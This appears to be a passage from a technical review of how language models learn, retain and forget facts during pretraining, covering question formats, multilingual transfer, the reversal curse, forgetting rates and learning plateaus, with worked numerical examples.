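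A further experiment suggests that a model draws on components it uses for other question formats when it reasons in writing before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off a Gemma 2 model's components for the tested format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off components for another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. A test that allows reasoning may therefore detect a fact that a direct question misses.

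### The same fact in twelve languages

Translating a question changes its words and often its script, but not the fact or the task. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the first 400,000 training steps of an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. The model trained mainly on English text, and by step 50,000 it answered about 80% of the English questions correctly. It improved little after that. Accuracy in most other languages stayed far lower. It typically levelled off before step 2,000 in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but kept rising in French, Spanish and Catalan.

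When the model answered a question correctly in another language, it almost always answered it correctly in English too, but it often failed in other languages on questions it could answer in English. A researcher who tested only in Korean would have missed many facts that the model could already state in English.

Much of the difference comes from how often the training text mentions a fact. Liu and colleagues estimated this by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its object. At step 400,000, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 but strong by step 30,000.

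Frequency is less useful for predicting whether the model knows a single fact. The researchers chose the best cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would know every fact above it and no fact below it. These predictions were right for 82% of facts in English, where the cut-off was 108 documents, but for only 60% in Spanish. The model also correctly answered 209 questions in Arabic and 248 in Ukrainian about facts below the cut-off, compared with seven in English.

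Liu and colleagues attribute most of these surprising successes to transfer from English, and they have some evidence. The model's activations were more similar to those for the English versions on these questions than on questions about rare facts that it got wrong. But a clear and lasting gap between the two groups opened only after about 50,000 steps, whereas in Arabic, Greek and Korean the model answered over 60% of these questions correctly within the first 20,000. The activations therefore can't explain much of the early success.

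Guessing may account for some of the surprising successes, many of which involved relations with few possible answers, such as the continent of a country or the religion of a person. A model that has learned which answers are common can get some of these right without transferring anything. Transfer seems more convincing where languages share names and spellings, as with France and Paris in English and French, but the counts are less reliable there because a search for the two names finds documents in both languages. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to control which facts appear in which language during training, which this study did not do.

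### From A to B but not back

Even within one language and one format, a model may retrieve a fact in only one direction. A person who remembers that "Ilse Varnholt's husband is Tomas Reck" can also answer "Who is Tomas Reck's wife?", but a model trained on that sentence may not be able to. Reversing a fact means swapping the two names and replacing the relation with its inverse, here "husband" with "wife". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that swapping the names alone does not always give a valid inverse, and a test that did so would penalise models for correct answers.

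Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) coined the name "reversal curse" in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented celebrities. The model named the right person from a description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but almost never when they put the name first. In the name-first case, the log probability of the correct name was no higher than that of a random name, so even the most sensitive behavioural score showed no trace of the fact in reverse. Paraphrases and larger models didn't help, but the models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

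Berglund and colleagues also found 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs for which GPT-4 could name the parent when given the celebrity. When given the parent, it could name the celebrity for only 33% of them. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers selected pairs that the model already knew in one direction. The training text probably also names Tom Cruise before his mother far more often than the reverse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that models would still have trouble reversing facts even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare.

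More recent work suggests that word order is the main cause. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. After training on "A is the father of B", the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy under suitable conditions. They had never seen that statement, but the question gives A and asks for B, which matches the order of the training sentence. They did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the original relation but gives B and asks for A. For facts about jobs, where the training text included both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

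Changes to training can reduce the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the fine-tuning data that raised a billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50%. But a model that succeeds in both directions may still have learned each direction as a separate fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the first-named entity. Inside one such model, a linear classifier couldn't tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. A more complicated connection between a fact and its reverse might still exist, but the result resembles the separate components that Elhelo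 and colleagues found for different formats.

In large commercial models, the gap is now modest for well-documented facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it could complete in their original context when tested in the direction of the source text, and 74% when tested in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine points to two. GPT-5's training text may well have included these facts in both orders, so the figures don't show that it can reverse a fact that appeared there in only one. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) tested models on invented facts that appeared in their training text in only one order, and found that reasoning helped somewhat but reversal remained "a persistent challenge".

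In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that the answer options let the model use the direction it learned. If the options for "Who is Tomas Reck's wife?" include Ilse Varnholt, the model can start from her name and recall her husband.

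Results from Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, support this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and other models on the same kind of invented celebrities. When the training sentences began with the name, Llama 3 scored only 2.7 out of 100 at producing the name from the description, but it picked the right name from four options 78.3% of the time. When the sentences began with the description, it scored 86.1 at producing the name but only 31.4% on multiple choice, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Starting from the names in the options did not help this second model because it had never learned to go from a name to a description. Lin and colleagues also found that when models wrote out their reasoning, they usually began with a name, even if this led them to the wrong answer. A model can therefore fail a multiple-choice question about a fact that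 it can state without seeing any options.

### What one format can date

A genuine pass shows that the model had the fact by that checkpoint, in a form it could use to answer that question. The step S at which the model first holds usable information about fact f is therefore no later than the smallest E(f, t) over all the formats, languages and directions that a researcher tries. Adding another kind of question can move this limit earlier but never later. It also adds another chance of a lucky pass, so researchers need to ask the same questions about the invented people who serve as controls.

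A model may fail one kind of question about a fact it has already learned, so a failure doesn't show that it learned the fact later. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the model passed the true-or-false test for fewer than a quarter of the facts at any checkpoint before the long-document stage, although it could already complete sentences about many of them at step 70,000. A researcher who used only true-or-false questions would have concluded that the model learned most of these facts more than a million steps later than it did.

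If there is time to test only one format, completion in the language and word order of the training text is probably the best choice. It becomes usable early, and facts that pass it usually carry over to other formats. But it had the lowest rate of facts meeting their deadline, so failing to complete a sentence is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. One format is enough when the question is about that format, such as which checkpoint can first answer an open question in English. But testing one format can't show that the model had no usable form of the fact before then.

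## What happens to a fact each time the model reads it?

When a language model trains on text that states a fact, the probability it gives to that fact jumps within a few dozen steps, then fades as training continues on other text. The model learns the fact only if it trains on it again before losing too much of the earlier gain. The most detailed evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented passages into the pretraining of OLMo and tested the model at every training step to capture changes that occur between checkpoints.

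### Inserting invented passages

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about things that don't exist. In one passage, about the government of Mars, the prime minister is called Zorgon and his deputy is called Calidus. These facts cannot have been in the model's earlier training data, so any knowledge of them must come from the inserted text.

For each passage they prepared 15 unfinished sentences, or 1,800 in all, and measured the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending. Five copy sentences from the passage word for word and test memorisation. Five reword those sentences but keep the ending. The other five are meant to test composition, the ability to combine information from several sentences, but some are easier than that. For example, the model has to complete a statement that the Zorgon-Calidus government sped up the transition of the Martian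 "democratic system", which is almost the same as a single sentence in the passage.

The researchers resumed pretraining on OLMo's own training data from three OLMo checkpoints, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, and an inserted passage replaced part of one sequence. Of the 120 inserted passages, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times unchanged, 100 steps apart, and 40 appeared on that same schedule but reworded each time. After these 1,000 steps, the model trained on ordinary text for 1,500 more.

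### Measuring the jump and the loss

An exposure takes more than one step to have its full effect. The training algorithm moves the parameters according to a running average of recent batches, so each batch also influences later updates. With OLMo's settings, a batch's weight in this average shrinks by a tenth at every step and is down to about 0.5% after 50 steps. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest log probability in the 50 steps after each exposure. They call the step where it occurs the local acquisition maximum.

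Let ℓ(t) be the log probability of the correct ending of one test sentence just before training step t, and let tᵢ be the step of the i-th exposure. The local acquisition maximum is

mᵢ = the step t, with tᵢ < t ≤ tᵢ + 50, at which ℓ(t) is highest

Effectivity is the size of the jump that follows an exposure:

effectivity = ℓ(mᵢ) − ℓ(tᵢ)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that the model still has t steps after its last peak. If there were N exposures, it is

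R(t) = [ℓ(m_N + t) − ℓ(t₁)] / [ℓ(m_N) − ℓ(t₁)]

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the log probability is back where it was before the first exposure. Suppose the log probability of Tromsø as Ilse Varnholt's hometown starts at −9.2. Ten exposures raise it to −6.2, and 1,000 steps later it has fallen to −8.1. The total gain was 3.0 and the model has kept 1.1 of it, so R is 0.37.

Both measures count the rise to the highest point as learning, but log probabilities fluctuate from step to step, so the highest of 50 values will usually be above the starting value even if the model has learned nothing. The measured jumps are therefore probably somewhat too large, and part of the drop just after a peak may only be the end of a random upward fluctuation. The same calculation on passages the model never trained on would show the size of this error.

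### What each exposure adds

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the log probability rose right after each exposure and then began to fall, in all three kinds of test. The jump was largest for exact wording, smaller for reworded sentences and smallest for composition. When the passages were reworded each time, the gap between exact and reworded sentences almost disappeared.

The first exposure raised the fact's probability the most, and later exposures each raised it by about the same amount. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact by accumulating many small gains, each of which partly fades. On this account, no single exposure teaches the model the fact, although its top answer may still change abruptly when the correct answer's probability passes that of a rival.

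The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, even when both trained at the same initial learning rate, which sets the size of each update. But the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the one from 170 billion. If more pretraining doesn't increase the gain per exposure, a model late in training knows more facts because it has had more exposures to more of them, not because it learns faster.

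### How fast the gain fades

When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, the points lay close to a straight line. R² was above 0.80 for exact and reworded sentences and above 0.65 for composition. The steepness of the line gives a decay constant, a:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

A larger constant means faster forgetting. These are the values for the 7-billion-parameter model, by the amount of pretraining before the experiment:

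| Inserted text | Test | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Exact wording | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical copies | Reworded | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical copies | Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | Exact wording | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrases | Reworded | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases | Composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

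The model gained least on the composition tests but usually forgot that gain most slowly.

The formula doesn't give the base of its logarithm, but values in an appendix table imply that it must be 10. The decay constant is therefore the share of the gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. The table lists the point at which each line would reach zero, measured in the logarithm of tokens, and most of the values are around 11. In base 10, that is 100 billion tokens, or about 24,000 steps. With natural logarithms, it would be e¹¹, or about 60,000 tokens, which is less than 2% of a single batch. The model would then have lost the whole gain before finishing one more step, and the experiments show that it did not.

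Take the checkpoint from 500 billion tokens, with paraphrased passages and tests in the exact wording. The decay constant is 0.21 and the line reaches zero at 10^11.37 tokens, which is 234 billion tokens or about 56,000 steps. Working backwards from there puts R at about 1 one step after the peak, so

R(t) ≈ 1 − 0.21 × log₁₀ t

Applied to the invented figures for Varnholt's hometown, this gives:

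| Steps since the last peak | Share of gain left | Log probability of Tromsø | Probability of Tromsø |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −6.2 | 1 in 490 |
| 10 | 79% | −6.8 | 1 in 930 |
| 100 | 58% | −7.5 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 37% | −8.1 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 16% | −8.7 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 56,000 | 0% | −9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |

The model loses as much of the gain between steps 100 and 1,000 as it did between steps 10 and 100. Chang and colleagues call this a power law. Strictly, the probability follows a power law, not the gain, because the logarithm of the probability falls by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in time t. In this example, the probability is roughly (1/490) × t^−0.27.

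Forgetting at this rate makes it harder to tell from checkpoints when a model learned a fact. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If it forgets at a similar rate, a checkpoint saved ten steps after the model reads a fact will show about four-fifths of the gain, and one saved 1,000 steps after will show little more than a third. The model can therefore pass a test on a fact at one checkpoint and fail it at the next because it trained on the fact shortly before the first.

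Chang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with batches of 128 stretches instead of 2,048. Each exposure then produced a bigger jump, presumably because the passage made up a larger share of its batch, but the model forgot faster. In the worked example, the decay constant rises from 0.21 to 0.31, and the line reaches zero after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 234 billion. Because each step now covers 16 times less text, this 85-fold drop in tokens is only about a fivefold drop in steps, from 56,000 to 10,500. The researchers also reset the state of the training algorithm for these runs, so batch size was not the only thing that changed.

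Part of the fading comes from weight decay, which most developers use in training and which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, regardless of the text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) studied test questions that leak into pretraining data and found the same spike and decline. It also found that the weight decay setting affects how fast the model forgets. The rest of the fading presumably comes from later batches, which change the same parameters in other ways.

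### Do later checkpoints learn less?

Researchers disagree about whether a model learns equally well throughout pretraining. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the same invented passages and family of checkpoints, and found that later checkpoints acquired less new knowledge and forgot more of what they already had.

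They trace this to how the model uses its feed-forward layers. Each layer holds a large set of stored vectors, and for every token it adds them up with different weights. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each weight over many tokens and scaled the averages so that they sum to 1. If the results are p₁, p₂ and so on, the layer's entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

H is high when the model draws on many vectors about equally and low when it relies on a few. The sum of H over all layers, called knowledge entropy, fell steadily during pretraining. The researchers argue that as it falls, new facts keep overwriting the same few vectors. When they increased the activity of little-used vectors, the model learned more and forgot less, though it still did worse than an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy.

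The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than it seems. Kim and colleagues trained the checkpoints on biomedical abstracts instead of OLMo's usual data, and compared log probabilities before and after all of that training. Their result therefore combines the jumps with the forgetting between them. They also used a learning rate of 0.0004 in most experiments, about four times the rate the 7-billion-parameter OLMo had reached by 1.5 trillion tokens.

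One of Chang and colleagues' checks also suggests this. When they trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the jumps stayed about equal, but the decay constant for identical copies and exact wording rose from 0.29 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.35 at the latest. A late checkpoint may well gain as much from an exposure as an early one but lose it faster if the learning rate stays high. The learning rate falls during normal pretraining, which would hide the effect.

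### Identical copies and paraphrases

Chang and colleagues report that the model forgets faster after identical copies than after paraphrases. In their table of decay constants, paraphrases have the lower value in seven of nine comparisons, the same value in one and a higher value in one. But identical copies produced bigger jumps, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the model had kept a similar amount from both.

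The evidence for a difference in forgetting is fairly weak. The two conditions used different passages, which could explain some of the gap. The gap is also missing from several other runs. In the billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, the constants were higher after paraphrases (0.26 for both exact and reworded sentences) than after identical copies (0.24 for exact sentences and 0.22 for reworded ones). With small batches, the two conditions never differed by more than 0.03.

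A better reason to expect varied text to teach facts more effectively is that it changes how the model can use what it keeps. In *Hubble*, a set of models built for studying memorisation, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into the pretraining data, either as identical copies or as paraphrases. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model a biography in its original wording with one detail missing and had it choose the detail from a list. It was right 100% of the time after training on identical copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies that appeared many times in training. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that repeated wording ties a detail to the surrounding words instead of the name.

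Paraphrasing has limits, though. After training on paraphrases, the billion-parameter Hubble model could not generate any of the missing details from a name alone. Neither model did better than chance on MMLU questions after training on reworded versions that included the answers.

*FictionalQA* (2025) compared different kinds of documents about the same invented events. Models improved least at answering questions after training on structured lists of the facts, and more after training on more varied documents. But some of the results suggest that models were partly learning what the invented texts had in common, not the individual facts. That could also have affected Chang and colleagues' scores, since a model that has trained ten times on passages about Zorgon may assign his name a higher probability in any sentence about the government of Mars.

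### The learnability threshold

If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the next exposure, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures at which the gains can still accumulate. They suggest that this is why models have trouble with long-tail facts, which appear only rarely in the training data.

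For the 7-billion-parameter model, the lines reach zero between 72 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the inserted text and the test. In the worked example, the line reaches zero at 234 billion tokens. If the same figure held for Olmo 3, whose first stage of pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a fact repeated once every 234 billion tokens would appear about 25 times in that stage.

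Chang and colleagues measured the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, and by then the model in the worked example still had about a third of its gain. They estimated the point of complete loss by extending the straight line to 56,000 steps, 37 times further than their data go.

Other curves would fit the measured part about as well. For example, if the share of the gain left after t steps were R(t) = t^−0.15, it would stay within nine percentage points of the straight line for the first 1,500 steps. But the model would still have 19% of its gain at 56,000 steps and would never lose all of it. There would then be no threshold, and even very rare exposures would add up a little. The researchers also estimated the threshold after ten exposures close together, while a rare fact gets its exposures one at a time. They note that the true threshold may differ from the point where the line reaches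 zero and probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the data.

Even if the line is right, the threshold is unlikely to be a sharp boundary. Suppose that a model meets a fact at regular intervals, that every exposure adds the same gain, and that each gain fades separately according to the formula in the worked example. The total stops growing once old gains fade as fast as new ones arrive. Just before each new exposure, the model would then have the following:

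| Steps between exposures | Accumulated gain, in multiples of one jump |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 52 |
| 1,000 | about 5 |
| 10,000 | about 0.4 |
| 60,000 | 0 |

This calculation is rough, because real gains probably don't fade independently. But it suggests that even when a fact is well inside the threshold, its probability can level off far below what it needs to become the model's answer.

### Longer tests of the account

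Wei and colleagues tested this over a much longer stretch of training. They trained six models with a billion parameters each on 100 billion tokens, and inserted texts only during one half or one quarter of the run. They tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, up to step 48,000. For texts inserted 256 times, recall rose while the insertions continued, peaked after the last one and then decayed. The final model showed no memorisation of the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

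The models in the first-quarter run trained on 75 billion tokens (36,000 steps) after the last insertion. Chang and colleagues' lines for identical copies and exact wording reach zero at 40 and 60 billion tokens for the two later checkpoints of OLMo's billion-parameter model. Those lines would therefore predict complete forgetting by the end of this run, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' result.

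The agreement is encouraging but only rough. Hubble's batches were half the size of OLMo's, and its learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the run. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds, since a more sensitive test might still find a trace of the text. A model changes most in the first quarter of training, which might also make text from that period fade faster.

Their results on corpus size fit a gradual threshold better than a sharp one. With the same number of copies, models memorised less well in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Sixty-four copies are on average 1.6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 7.8 billion in the larger, and both intervals are far below the estimated thresholds. A single copy of a test question was also enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks by the end of the 100-billion-token runs. This gain is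 an average across questions and could come mostly from those seen late in training, but it shows that one exposure can have a lasting effect on at least some questions.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) saw the same pattern when they retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 100,000 steps. They tracked three whole batches of text instead of single facts. The likelihood the model assigned to each batch rose sharply right after it trained on that batch, and then much of the gain disappeared.

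They also tried to make the model learn a set of invented facts by the end of the run. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear in the upcoming text to keep that probability close to a planned path. The final probability was 0.05, compared with a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions about the facts correctly. Continued exposure can therefore help a model retain a fact, but a model of this size gained only modest knowledge even when a program adjusted the exposure.

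### When more exposure does not help

Repeated exposure to a fact doesn't always improve a model's accuracy on it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training OLMo and Llama chat models for several passes through a fixed set of documents. Factual accuracy often rose early and then fell, even as the models kept getting better at predicting the text. With one training method, OLMo's accuracy reached 49% on the second pass and then declined within a few more passes.

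This is hard to explain as a sum of fading gains. Part of the reason may be that Chang and colleagues measured only log probabilities, not generated answers, so their account doesn't cover a model that gets better at predicting a text but worse at answering questions about it. Repeated training on a small set of documents also differs from pretraining, where nearly every batch is new.

A model can also stop giving an answer because it now ranks another one higher. O'Neill and colleagues taught models invented facts, one after another in series of 20, by repeating statements of each one. Across several series, they examined 54 facts about which the model could no longer answer any strict question. Of the 327 wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact the model learned later. The earlier fact may still have been in the parameters but ranked below the newer one.

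Timing repetitions well can slow forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) adapted the scheduling method of flashcard programs to decide when a model should train again on old examples during further pretraining. On facts from Wikipedia, the model retained 49.0% of its old knowledge with scheduled reviews, but only 27.4% when it reviewed whichever examples were currently hardest for it. However, it learned the new facts better when it reviewed the hardest examples.

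## Does a fact appear gradually or all at once?

A single fact usually seems to strengthen gradually as a language model trains on it, even when the model's answer changes suddenly. The ability to store facts of that kind at all can develop more abruptly, at least in small models trained on invented biographies.

### How a steady gain becomes a sudden answer

Suppose the model starts with a log probability of −6 for Tromsø as Ilse Varnholt's hometown, and each exposure to the fact adds 0.5. For simplicity, assume that the model forgets nothing between exposures and that Oslo, the most likely wrong answer, stays at a probability of 0.3.

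| Exposures | Log probability of Tromsø | Probability of Tromsø | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.002 | Oslo |
| 4 | −4.0 | 0.02 | Oslo |
| 8 | −2.0 | 0.14 | Oslo |
| 9 | −1.5 | 0.22 | Oslo |
| 10 | −1.0 | 0.37 | Tromsø |
| 11 | −0.5 | 0.61 | Tromsø |

The model's answer switches at the tenth exposure, although that exposure adds no more to the log probability than any other. The probability also seems to rise suddenly after a slow start, because each exposure multiplies it by about 1.65. It rises by 0.13 over the first eight exposures and by 0.47 over the next three.

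The switch is this sharp only if the program always picks the most likely answer. Chatbots often choose at random according to the probabilities instead, in which case Tromsø would come up in 22% of replies after nine exposures and 37% after ten.

When the model switches also depends on the wrong answer's probability. If Oslo's probability were 0.2, the model would switch at the ninth exposure, and if it were 0.4, at the eleventh. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found the same dependence in real models. They measured how closely scores on individual test questions followed training computation, across models of different sizes and checkpoints of the same model. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75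 with computation. When they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy followed computation even less closely. The moment when the right answer overtakes the others is therefore harder to predict than the right answer's probability.

Answers several tokens long can make the rise look steeper still. Suppose Varnholt's date of birth takes three tokens, for the day, month and year, and the model gives each correct token the same probability q. The whole date then has probability q³, which rises from 0.13 to 0.51 when q rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With five such tokens, it would rise from 0.03 to 0.33. If the program picks the most likely token each time, the date is correct only once all three tokens are. The effect is smaller for most names, because a model that has produced the first part of "Tromsø"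 will give the rest a high probability.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have also debated whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option ranks first.

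They also rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy on longer sums stayed near zero in smaller models and then rose sharply in larger ones. When they counted the number of wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Testing on more problems showed that even the small models got some right.

The argument applies equally to checkpoints of one model and explains the switch from Oslo to Tromsø, but it doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters about every 43 billion tokens of training. They compared the results with the pretraining loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. On MMLU, the models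 scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

On TriviaQA, which asks for facts directly, the same models improved smoothly from the start. MMLU's multiple-choice format alone can't explain the difference, because the models also improved smoothly on a reading test with similar options. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder. But the TriviaQA curve is an average, so it could hide sudden changes in performance on individual facts.

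The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and a task on the chemical elements, show jumps whichever score is used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Both sides may be right about different tasks. A smooth score removes a jump that the scoring created, but it can also stay flat for a long time and then change. In that case, something in the model or its training must explain the delay.

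### A plateau before the first facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found such a delay in small transformers trained only on biographies of invented people. Their main model had eight layers and 44 million parameters. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city.

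The researchers prepared 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model could not pass the test by memorising whole sentences. They shuffled the order of the sentences and generated a new biography each time a person appeared. In every sentence, the name and the type of attribute came before the answer, so a model with perfect knowledge could predict every answer.

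To tell when the model had learned something about individuals, Zucchet and colleagues calculated the best score a model could get without any such knowledge. For example, employers came from a list of 500 companies. A model that has learned the list but not who works where can do no better than give each company a probability of 1 in 500, which is a log probability of about −6.2. They call the equivalent average for all six attributes the no-knowledge baseline, and the sizes of their lists give it a log probability of about −6.8. A model that scores higher on average must have learned something about particular people.

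Training went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned what kinds of answers to expect, such as company names after "works for", and its score reached the baseline. The score then stayed there, sometimes for a long time, while the model gave almost no correct answers. Finally, the score rose above the baseline as the model gradually learned who had which attributes. The same pattern appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of people, in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network, which passes information along the text without attention.

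This plateau appears in the loss itself, so the scoring did not create it. The loss is an average over all the people, though, so it shows when the model started learning about individuals in general but not how suddenly it learned any one person's employer.

The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often but the plateau lasts about twice as long, so each person has appeared roughly the same number of times when it ends. Zucchet and colleagues see this as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person rather than varying at random.

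When the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. A sharp rise in an answer's probability is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned a fact. Testing the model on the invented people used as controls would reveal this problem.

### What forms during the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model spends the plateau developing the attention patterns it needs for recall. For the model to learn that Varnholt grew up in Tromsø, the training algorithm has to connect an error at "Tromsø" with her name. If the model mostly attends to "grew up in" when it predicts the town, the correction mainly affects what it has stored about those words, and the model learns little about her.

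They tested this by training a reference model and saving checkpoints. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters on the same text, but replaced its attention patterns throughout training with those from one of the checkpoints. The rest of the new model learned from scratch. The later the checkpoint, the faster the new model learned, and most of this improvement came from changes in the attention patterns during the reference model's plateau. With attention patterns from after that plateau, the new model had no plateau.

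The one exception was that patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model had learned to attend to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which helps it guess a plausible company but reduces its attention to the name. Its attention to the name then increased throughout the plateau.

This is good evidence that attention causes the delay, but it doesn't identify which attention components are responsible. The experiment replaced all of them at once, and the increase in attention to names is only a correlation. The borrowed patterns also came from a model trained on the same people, so patterns from a model trained on different people would make a cleaner test.

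A simplified theory shows why learning might start so slowly. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed a transformer with a single layer. In their model, each word contributes to the score of an answer by an amount

contribution = z × y

Here z is the attention the word receives and y is the strength of the stored link between the word and the answer. In a product like this, the size of each update to one factor depends on the other, so neither can grow quickly while both are small.

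Suppose z and y both start at 0.01 and grow tenfold every 1,000 steps. The contribution of Varnholt's name to the score for Tromsø is then 0.0001 at the start, 0.01 after 1,000 steps and 1 after 2,000. On a graph, nothing seems to happen for the first 1,000 steps, although both numbers are growing at a constant rate. Wang and colleagues assume that attention changes much more slowly than the stored links, so they did not study this case of equal growth. Zucchet and colleagues mention a similar explanation for the plateau, in which the parameters sit at a point where the loss is almost flat in every direction. This is compatible with the statistical explanation, and both may contribute.

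### How uneven data shorten the plateau

Real text mentions a few people very often and most people rarely. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the i-th person appear with a probability proportional to i^−α. With α = 0, everyone appears equally often, and with a larger α, people near the top of the list appear more often than the rest. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people.

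With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the top 1% would account for about 23% of the biographies, while the person in the middle of the list would appear half as often as under an even distribution. The model can develop its recall patterns on the frequent people, whom it sees many times in a short period, and then apply those patterns to everyone else. But it takes longer to learn about the rare people. If α is too high, the plateau gets longer again, probably because the model memorises the most frequent people and learns nothing that carries over to the others.

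Changing the distribution during training can avoid this trade-off. When the researchers trained the model on a subset of the people first and then on everyone equally, it recalled more facts by the end than with any fixed distribution they compared. This suggests that the recall patterns carry over from one group of people to another.

Exposures during the plateau may therefore contribute very little to learning the fact. Zucchet and colleagues make the stronger claim that the final model retains nothing from the data it trained on before the plateau ended. If so, the number of exposures before a fact's emergence step can be misleading. If the model trained on the Varnholt sentence five times during the plateau and ten times afterwards, only the last ten may have helped it learn the fact.

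### Thresholds in data and model size

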